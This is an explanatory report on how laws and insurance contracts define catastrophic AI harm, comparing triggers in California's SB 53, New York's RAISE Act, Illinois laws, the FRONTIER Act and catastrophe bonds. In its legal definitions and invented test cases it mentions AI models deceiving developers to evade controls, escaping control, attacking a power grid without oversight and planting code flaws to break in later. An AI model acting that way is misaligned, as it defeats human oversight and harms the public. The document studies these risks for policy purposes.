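# How to Define Catastrophic AI Harm in Law and Insurance

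## What a catastrophe trigger is

A catastrophe trigger is a test, written in advance, that attaches a legal or financial consequence to a disaster or to the danger of one. Laws, insurance contracts and bonds all contain such tests. For example, a Caribbean government can receive money if a hurricane's central pressure falls low enough, and the US Treasury can cover part of insurers' losses if terrorist attacks cost them enough in one year. Insurers have used triggers for decades, and legislators and financiers are now writing them for artificial intelligence. California enacted a law in September 2025 that requires developers of the largest AI models to plan for "catastrophic risk" and report certain incidents. Other proposals would use a bond to pay for an AI disaster, or let a government block a dangerous model before its release.

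All of these need wording that separates a catastrophe from an ordinary mishap. That wording is harder to write for AI than for a storm, which has a name, a date and a path. An AI model might do its damage at one power station in an afternoon, cost hundreds of thousands of businesses a little each, or leave behind a weakness that nobody exploits for a year. A test can be based on financial losses, on deaths and injuries, or on some measurable fact such as the length of an outage. Each choice covers some of these harms and misses others.

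### The seven parts

A parametric trigger depends on a measurable fact about an event, not on the loss it causes. Jamaica's hurricane cover has used one. In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a stated disaster occurs, to give the island $150 million of cover. After Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, an outside firm, AIR Worldwide Corporation, checked the storm's central pressure and path against levels fixed in the bond. On 7 November the World Bank (2025) announced a full payout, without anyone having to add up the damage first. This did not put investors off, and demand exceeded supply when the World Bank (2026) sold a $200 million replacement in May 2026.

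Congress created the US government's terrorism backstop in 2002 to share insurers' losses from terrorism, but not every terrorist incident qualifies, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains that insurers pay their customers' claims and then ask the Treasury for partial repayment. The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack, which must alone have caused more than $5 million in losses. The year's terrorism losses must also pass $200 million in total, and each insurer must bear a share of its own losses before it receives federal money. The Service recorded no certified attacks and no federal payments. The program runs to the end of 2027 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

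Both triggers come apart into the same seven pieces.

| Part | Question it settles | Jamaica's 2024 bond | US terrorism backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What does the test measure? | Central pressure and path of a storm | Insured losses in dollars |
| Threshold | How much is enough? | Levels fixed in the bond | Over $5 million for the attack and over $200 million for the year |
| Unit | One incident, or several together? | One storm | One attack for the lower sum, all the year's attacks for the higher |
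| Causal link | What must have caused the harm? | No proof of damage needed | An act of terrorism |
| Time window | Over what period? | The bond's three years | One year for the $200 million |
| Decider | Who says the test is met? | An independent calculation agent | The Treasury Secretary |
| Consequence | What follows? | $150 million for Jamaica | Federal payment of 80% of losses above insurers' deductibles |

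The other parts of a trigger can matter more than the threshold, though public argument tends to focus on the threshold because it is a number. Sixty attacks costing $4 million each would total $240 million, which is above the annual figure, but the Secretary could not certify any of them because each falls below the $5 million floor. Two attacks costing $120 million each would reach the same total and could qualify. Who decides matters just as much. The text of the Act on GovInfo makes the Secretary's decision final and bars courts from reviewing it, so a loss of any size counts only if one official certifies it as terrorism.

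For AI, the causal link will probably be the hardest part of the trigger to write, because someone must judge whether a model caused a loss or was merely running when a person or another program caused it. By contrast, anyone with the right instruments can confirm a storm's pressure.

### Could it happen, or has it happened?

A catastrophe trigger can be a risk test, which is met when a model could cause a catastrophe, or a harm test, which is met when a catastrophe has occurred. People often confuse the two because the same words and numbers appear in both.

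California's SB 53 contains a risk test, a harm test and a test based on a model's behavior. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This is a risk test, and a model can meet it without hurting anyone. The term "critical safety incident" includes the harm that results when such a risk comes true, which is a harm test. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This third test requires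 the deception to have happened but does not require anyone to have been harmed.

The two tests require different evidence. A harm test requires death certificates, invoices and an account of what went wrong. A risk test requires forecasts, and its number describes the scenario that people fear. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for apparently treating $999 million of damage and 49 deaths as no problem. This criticism applies more to a harm test, where the 50th or 51st death can change the outcome, than to a risk test, because no evaluator can distinguish a model that might kill 49 people from one that might kill 51.

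The tests also fail in different ways. A careless developer may pass a harm test for years by luck. A risk test may block a model that would never have hurt anyone, and nobody finds out because the model stays off the market.

### What a trigger sets in motion

The mildest consequence is a duty to plan or report. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

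A trigger can also change who is liable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) discusses strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for certain catastrophic AI harms. It also discusses making the rest of the industry cover what a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Either rule needs a threshold above which it applies instead of ordinary liability law.

A trigger can also release money from an insurer, a bond's investors or the state. Coverage for US nuclear accidents combines private and public funds. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest.

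The most drastic consequence is a halt to deployment. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would let a government agency seek fines or a ban on further releases if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite a model's safeguards. Actual incidents would be reported separately, within 15 days. TechSpot, citing Politico, reported that under the later draft bill an evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block models and a duty of care for AI firms.

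Governments can halt a model without a predefined trigger. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The government said it was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticised the lack of any binding framework behind the order. The department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic promised, among other things, to report malicious activity, but DW reported that the department could reimpose them if circumstances changed. Neither Anthropic nor its customers could have looked up beforehand what would trigger the order or end it.

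How late a trigger may be depends on which of these consequences it sets off. Measuring a loss takes time. Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* describes how Property Claim Services (PCS), the insurance industry's main source of US catastrophe loss figures, surveys insurers after a disaster. A preliminary estimate usually appears after about two weeks. The final estimate took four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 months for Hurricane Katrina, partly because adjusters could not reach some of the damage and lawsuits were pending.

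A two-year wait was workable for the terrorism backstop because insurers pay their customers first and the Treasury settles with the insurers afterwards. But delay caused problems after Typhoon Jebi hit Japan, when the lack of a reliable industry loss figure left some investors' money locked up while the parties worked out what they owed. For a government that needs cash to clear roads and reopen hospitals, money that arrives two years later is close to useless. A halt triggered by harm comes too late to prevent that harm, though it might prevent a second disaster. Compensation, however, requires a loss, so a forecast alone cannot determine what anyone is owed.

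### Insurance in one example

Suppose a delivery company insures itself against mistakes by the AI agent that plans its routes. It pays a premium, the yearly price of cover, of $80,000. The deductible, the part of each loss that the company bears itself, is $100,000. The limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $5 million. A $2 million mistake would cost the company $100,000 and the insurer $1.9 million. A $6 million mistake would exhaust the limit and leave the company to pay $1 million. Deductibles save the insurer money, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists them among the tools against moral hazard, which is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss.

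Suppose the insurer has 1,000 such customers and collects $80 million a year in premiums. If 20 of them have a $2 million loss, claims come to $38 million, and the rest goes to expenses, protection against worse years and profit. This works as long as the mistakes are unrelated. But if the customers' agents all run on the same underlying model, one defect could cost 200 companies $2 million each in a week. Claims would then reach $380 million, nearly five years of premiums. Insurers call this build-up of exposure to a single source accumulation. It is a practical concern in AI because three providers account for over 80% of foundation-model deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

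The insurer can protect itself with reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. Suppose the reinsurer pays up to $200 million of any one event's loss above $60 million, and the insurer also sponsors a catastrophe bond for the next $100 million. Of the $380 million, the insurer bears the first $60 million, the reinsurer pays $200 million, the bond's investors lose $100 million, and the insurer bears the last $20 million. This assumes that the contracts treat the 200 losses as one event, which insurers call aggregation. If the contracts treated them as 200 separate events of $1.9 million each, none would come near $60 million and the reinsurer would owe nothing.

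A bond differs from reinsurance in that the money is already there. Investors hand over the $100 million at the start, and it sits in safe assets. If the trigger stays unmet they get it back when the bond matures, usually after three to five years according to the World Economic Forum (2025), and they collect regular payments in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) offers a guess at the price for AI. It assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund a year and adds four to six times that amount as the investors' reward for uncertainty:

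2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

The insurer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year on the bond in this example. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from.

The bond in the example is hypothetical, and no AI catastrophe bonds exist. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes their absence to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger, because an outage at a model provider or the withdrawal of a faulty model may not correspond closely to insurers' losses.

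### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Insurers consider a $380 million loss a catastrophe, but many people who write about AI policy would not, so the two groups can misunderstand each other for some time without noticing.

Insurers set a low bar for calling an event a catastrophe. PCS assigns a catastrophe number when it expects an event to cause more than $25 million of insured damage in the United States, spread over a significant number of policyholders and insurers. For cyber catastrophes the threshold is $250 million, according to Verisk's *PCS Global Specialty Lines*. Trout and colleagues say the industry generally uses the term for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They note that many in AI policy use "catastrophic risk" for something much larger, which they call "societal-scale" risk. Their rule of thumb for that is over $50 billion, or 2,000 times the PCS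 threshold. The attacks of 11 September 2001 would only just qualify, with direct losses that Trout and colleagues put at $42 billion for property and $14 billion for lives, in 2026 dollars.

The difference affects who can pay. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers but not overwhelm them. They expect governments to provide most of the money for societal-scale losses. California's $1 billion figure is much closer to the insurers' meaning of "catastrophe", even though the law's findings refer to biological attacks and loss of control.

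### Four test cases

The following cases are invented so that the different triggers can be compared on the same facts. They differ in how fast the harm arrives, how widely it spreads and how visible the cause is.

| Case | What happens | Harm | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid case | An AI agent acting without human oversight attacks a power grid | 70 deaths and $4 billion of loss | Three days |
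| Update case | A faulty model update reaches 400,000 business deployments and costs them $3,000 each on average | $1.2 billion of loss, no deaths | Nine days |
| Hidden flaw case | AI coding agents write the same security flaw into many programs, and unrelated criminals exploit it | $2.5 billion of loss | 14 months of writing, then three years of attacks |
| Chatbot case | Chatbots used by 100 million people cause some users to take their own lives | 60 extra suicides a year | Continuing |

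The table gives the causes as known facts, but nobody involved in the cases would have that knowledge. A business in the Update case sees its own $3,000 problem and may never hear of the other 399,999. In the Hidden flaw case, the victims know that criminals attacked them but may not know that an AI agent wrote the faulty code years before. The cause is hardest to see in the Chatbot case, where the chatbot causes 60 deaths among 100 million users, and no family, doctor or court could prove that any particular death was one of the 60.

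## How current AI laws define catastrophe

Three US states have written nearly the same definition of AI catastrophe into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both use California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A bill in Congress would apply the same thresholds nationally.

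Besides setting numerical thresholds, the laws require the model to do one of a short list of things, such as carry out a cyberattack on its own. This requirement probably excludes more cases than the thresholds do, though the thresholds get most of the attention. A model that cost businesses $50 billion through a simple malfunction would probably fall outside all three laws.

### California's definition, clause by clause

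The definition in SB 53 begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", but the statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". It sets numerical thresholds for how severe the outcome must be, but not for how likely. A 1% chance of 60 deaths is presumably material, but a one-in-100,000 chance might not be.

In practice, the developer answers that question first. Under the text in AGORA, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set particular standards for these disclosures, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, but a developer with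 a lax framework can easily comply with it.

The risk must come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under this definition before anyone outside the company uses it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

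The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. All the harm must come from "a single incident", which the statute does not define.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

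### What the model must do

A risk counts only if the incident would involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
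- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list is closed. Harm that arrives by any other route does not count at any size.

The list treats human involvement inconsistently. If a chatbot gives a terrorist expert help with a pathogen, the case is covered, because the weapons item applies even when the model merely assists. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the case is probably not covered, however many patients die, because the cyberattack item requires the model to act without meaningful oversight. The statute does not settle whether a criminal who gives an agent a target in the evening and checks the results in the morning is exercising meaningful oversight.

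The named crimes raise another difficulty because murder, extortion and theft all depend on the offender's intent. SB 53 compares the model's conduct with a human's but does not specify that human's state of mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an earlier California bill that addressed this with a test of whether the conduct would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". Without those words, a developer could argue that a model that killed people by mistake did nothing comparable to murder.

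### Reportable incidents and deadlines

SB 53 addresses actual harm by requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include realised catastrophes, some deception by models, loss of control of a frontier model, and unauthorized access to its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. Developers must report loss of control or unauthorized access if it causes a single death or bodily injury, a much lower threshold than the one for a catastrophe.

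Neither event has a monetary threshold. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control. The developer also would not have to report the theft of a model's weights as a theft until someone was injured. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a broader definition, which includes thefts of weights that lead to property loss. An employee may therefore be responsible for managing an incident that the developer does not have to report.

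The law is also ambiguous about when a catastrophic risk has materialized. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent attack that could have killed hundreds but instead injures 12 people and kills nobody. On one reading, the risk materialized when the attack happened, so the developer must report it. On another, the risk materializes only if the attack harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cautious company would report the attack, but the text does not clearly require it.

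California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours, and that period can begin once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate text of SB 315, has a similar 72-hour rule.

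When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. A developer that spends three weeks working out whether it lost control of its model could tell California that it discovered the incident only at the end of those three weeks. In New York or Illinois, the deadline would probably have passed by then. For the most urgent incidents, both states match California's 24-hour deadline. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms this for New York.

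California's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones face the civil penalty. Reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized annual summaries starting in January 2027.

### Where the numbers came from

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, used a figure of $500 million, half the later $1 billion. An early draft, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, applied it to a model's "hazardous capability", meaning its usefulness for causing harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. The $500 million threshold covered damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed autonomously. For weapons, the draft required "mass casualties" but didn't specify a number.

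By the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), mass casualties could also satisfy the cyberattack and crime tests. The bill counted damage from a "series of cyberattacks", so the attacks did not have to form one incident. It also covered a model that gave a human precise instructions for such an attack. The last clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation from 2026.

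This definition mattered because SB 1047 would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

SB 53 followed in 2025 with lighter duties and different thresholds. The July draft set them at more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September, amendments had lowered the casualty threshold to 50 and removed the references to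 a scheme, a course of conduct and assisting in a cyberattack.

According to the September analysis, the bill's author had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. The changes listed in the analysis include the exemption for public information and a rule that some incidents are reportable only if they cause actual harm. The list omits the lower casualty threshold, which broadened the bill. A reader who followed only that threshold would think the bill had become stricter over the summer, but most of the changes weakened it.

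New York's initial threshold was also 100 people. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least that many people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The model had to either enable a weapon of mass destruction or act, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence could qualify, so the Act covered more crimes than California's four named offences.

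Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's text almost word for word. Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and the agreed rewrite became law on 27 March 2026 (bill tracker LegiPlex, 2026). The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

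Illinois adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that the legislature passed the bill, SB 315, almost unanimously in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The main difference between the laws is that Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

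This agreement lets developers write one plan for all three states, but it is weak evidence that 50 people and $1 billion are the right numbers, because New York and Illinois copied them. The numbers may also last a long time. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers covered, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk". SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's inflation adjustment.

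### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Scott Franklin (R-Florida) proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors want uniform standards instead of differing state rules. Baeza Garcia traced the text to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

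The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the single-incident requirement, but changes the list of conduct. It adds "cyber weapon" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so the help would not have to be expert-level.

The cyber weapon change would cover a model that helps a human build a tool for attacking computers, even if the human stays in charge throughout. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 covered some assisted cyberattacks, but the three state laws do not. The bill does not define "cyber weapon," and a broad reading would include much of the attack code that security researchers routinely write to test defenses. The risk would still have to involve more than 50 people or $1 billion.

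The bill would also require more reports. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights, would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The reporting deadlines would be 72 hours and 24 hours, as in New York and Illinois.

For the very largest developers, a model that met the definition of catastrophic risk could still be acceptable. Licensed outside organizations would assess whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the size and probability of both. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The assessment includes probability, which SB 53 leaves out, but assessors would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and the bill provides no common unit for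 comparing them.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### The same threshold as a shield

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), used a similar threshold but would have had the opposite effect. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm counted only if the model enabled a weapon of mass destruction or, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The harm did not have to come from a single incident.

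A developer would not have been liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

This created an odd incentive around the threshold. A developer whose carelessness let its model enable $900 million of damage would face ordinary lawsuits, but could owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. Most laws impose heavier duties as harm grows, whereas this rule would have left no one to pay for the largest harms.

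OpenAI supported SB 3444. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the company said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and backed SB 3261, which combined incident reporting with child safety rules.

Two law professors also criticised SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, which are typically liable regardless of fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. The bill's text supports Weil's objection. A liability shield might be a reasonable trade for costly precautions, but the protocol needed only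 a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards.

Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it has not become law. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier AI law in July.

### No number, or a much larger one

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "serious incident" without a numerical threshold for harm. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

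A single death is enough to meet this definition, which does not list things the model must have done. The definition suits a reporting duty, because an unnecessary report takes some of a regulator's time, while a missing one may hide a pattern. It would work much less well for a bond, because investors could not price "serious harm to property" without knowing how much harm counts as serious.

AI companies have tended to set much higher thresholds in their own policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave examples on the same scale. The companies use these tests of risk to help decide what safeguards a model needs. The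 dollar figures are at least 100 times California's monetary threshold. A developer that planned only for harm that met its own definition could therefore overlook a model capable of causing a $5 billion disaster, a risk that SB 53 requires it to consider.

| Law, bill or policy | Status in December 2026 | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No release if the risk is unreasonable; reports within 72 hours |
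| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Replaced by the final text | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Published plans; reports within 15 days |
| SB 53, California | In force | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Published plans; reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, original text | Replaced by amendment | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Safety duties for large developers |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Published plans; reports within 72 hours |
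| SB 315, Illinois | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Plans and audits from 2028; reports within 72 hours |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Not enacted | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Protection from liability |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Not enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Plans, audits and outside assessment; reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | In force for general-purpose models | One | "Serious harm", no figure | Reports without undue delay |
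| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Company policy | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards for dangerous capabilities |

### The four test cases

The conduct list can be tested separately from the numbers, by looking only at what the model did in each of the four cases.

The Grid case meets it because an AI agent attacked a power grid without human oversight, and California, New York and Illinois all list that kind of cyberattack. If a saboteur had supervised the agent throughout, the cyberattack item would no longer apply, even though the attack would still have caused 70 deaths and $4 billion in losses. The FRONTIER Act might still cover the supervised attack if the agent had helped to build a cyber weapon.

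The Chatbot case probably falls outside SB 53. The chatbots talk to users without human supervision, so the result depends on whether their conduct would be murder or assault if a human did it. California treats deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide as a separate felony, which SB 53 does not list. SB 1047 was broader. It covered deaths that a model caused through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so chatbots that had urged people to kill themselves might have qualified. The EU definition requires no crime, but someone would still have to link a particular death to a chatbot.

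The Hidden flaw case does not qualify because the coding agents only wrote insecure programs, which is neither a cyberattack nor a listed crime. Humans carried out the later cyberattacks without the agents' help. The FRONTIER Act's wording would probably not change this, since a flaw is a weakness that a weapon can exploit, not a weapon itself. The case could qualify if the agents had planted the flaw on purpose so that they could break in later, but investigators would need evidence of that from code written years earlier.

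The Update case also appears to fail the conduct list. The faulty model did not help with a weapon, attack anyone's computers or steal. A business might argue that a model that ignores instructions is evading its user's control, but "evading" suggests escape or resistance, and this model worked badly until someone fixed it. The $1.2 billion loss is above California's monetary threshold, but the conduct requirement applies however large the loss is.

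In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature names both malfunctions and malicious use as sources of catastrophic risk. But the law's definition covers a malfunction only if it leads the model to do one of the things the definition lists. This omission is tolerable in a law about planning and reporting, because the 400,000 businesses could still sue or claim on their insurance. If an insurer or a bond issuer copied the definition to decide when to pay, those businesses would get nothing from that policy or bond.

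## Monetary thresholds

Whoever writes a $1 billion threshold has to choose which kinds of loss to add up, whose losses to include, and whether to count the whole loss or only the part that insurers pay. They also have to choose the date for the count and whether the threshold rises with inflation. The US laws on AI catastrophe settle few of these points. In the Update case, where a faulty model costs 400,000 businesses $1.2 billion, the choice of which kinds of loss to add up is enough to decide whether the total reaches California's threshold.

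### Lost business

In late August 2025 hackers attacked the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The company shut down its computer systems to contain the damage, and its British factories stood idle for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that the UK insurance industry set up to grade such events, put the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, apparently the highest of any cyber event in UK history. The vast majority of that cost was lost output at JLR and its suppliers. A test that counted only damaged, erased or stolen property and data would have included a small fraction of the total.

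Lost output is also hard to price. For JLR's factories, the Centre counted lost profit plus fixed costs, which a company pays whether or not it builds any cars. This came to £108 million a week for nearly 5,000 unbuilt vehicles, or about £21,600 per vehicle. Counting lost sales instead would have inflated the total, because a gearbox would be counted twice, in the supplier's lost sales and in the price of the car.

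Analysts put JLR's losses from the same shutdown at around £50 million a week, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. That comes to £250 million over five weeks, compared with £540 million at the Centre's rate. The analysts may have left out costs that the Centre included. A contract with a £400 million threshold would pay on the Centre's estimate but not on the analysts', so it would have to specify how to calculate losses as well as the threshold.

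### What "property" means in the AI laws

California's legislators changed the wording of the monetary test twice, and each version covers different losses. The final text of the vetoed SB 1047 referred to at least $500 million of "damage" from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It didn't require the damage to be to property, so a hospital's lost income could plausibly have counted. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, referred to "damage to rights in money or property". The enacted version of SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, refers to "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property as "tangible or intangible".

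Intangible property probably includes data, software and money in a bank account. The law does not settle whether the term also covers business a company loses when its systems fail.

The natural reading is that lost sales do not count as a loss of property. A shop whose payment system fails for a day still owns everything it owned the day before, since the sales it hoped to make were never its property. The deletion of "rights in money" supports this reading only weakly, because a shop has no right to the money of customers who have not yet bought anything.

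The best argument for counting lost business is that SB 53 excludes a fall in the value of shares. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exemption among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion, and the New York State Senate's bill has a section headed "Loss of equity". The exclusion would be unnecessary if property could be damaged only by breaking, erasing or taking it, which suggests that legislators thought a purely financial loss might otherwise count. But lawyers often add exclusions just to be safe, and a share is something its owner already has, unlike future sales.

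The table compares the Centre's categories, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*, with the likely result under SB 53.

| Kind of loss | Cyber Monitoring Centre | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Not named in its list | Counts |
| Destroyed data | Cost of restoring it counts | Probably counts |
| Stolen money and ransoms | Count | Probably count |
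| Lost business | Counts | Unclear, probably not |
| Investigation and clean-up | Count | Unclear |
| Fines and legal liability | Do not count | Probably do not count |
| Fall in share value | Not named in its list | Does not count |
| Losses to individuals | Do not count | Count if they are losses of property |

The Centre leaves out fines and liability because nobody knows their size soon after an event, and because they often move money between parties without adding to the total cost. Leaving them out makes sense for a quick estimate of national damage, but it would make no sense for an insurer that covers an AI developer against lawsuits, since liability is the only loss such an insurer pays for.

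Suppose that each business in the Update case loses $3,000 on average, made up as follows:

- $2,000 of lost business
- $600 of staff time and contractors' fees for the clean-up
- $400 of corrupted data and spoiled stock

If only the data and stock count as property, the total is 400,000 × $400 = $160 million. Adding the clean-up brings it to $400 million, and adding lost business brings it to $1.2 billion. The law requires more than $1 billion, so the total passes the threshold only if lost business counts. The same is true for any split in which lost business makes up at least a sixth of the $1.2 billion, because the remainder is then $1 billion or less.

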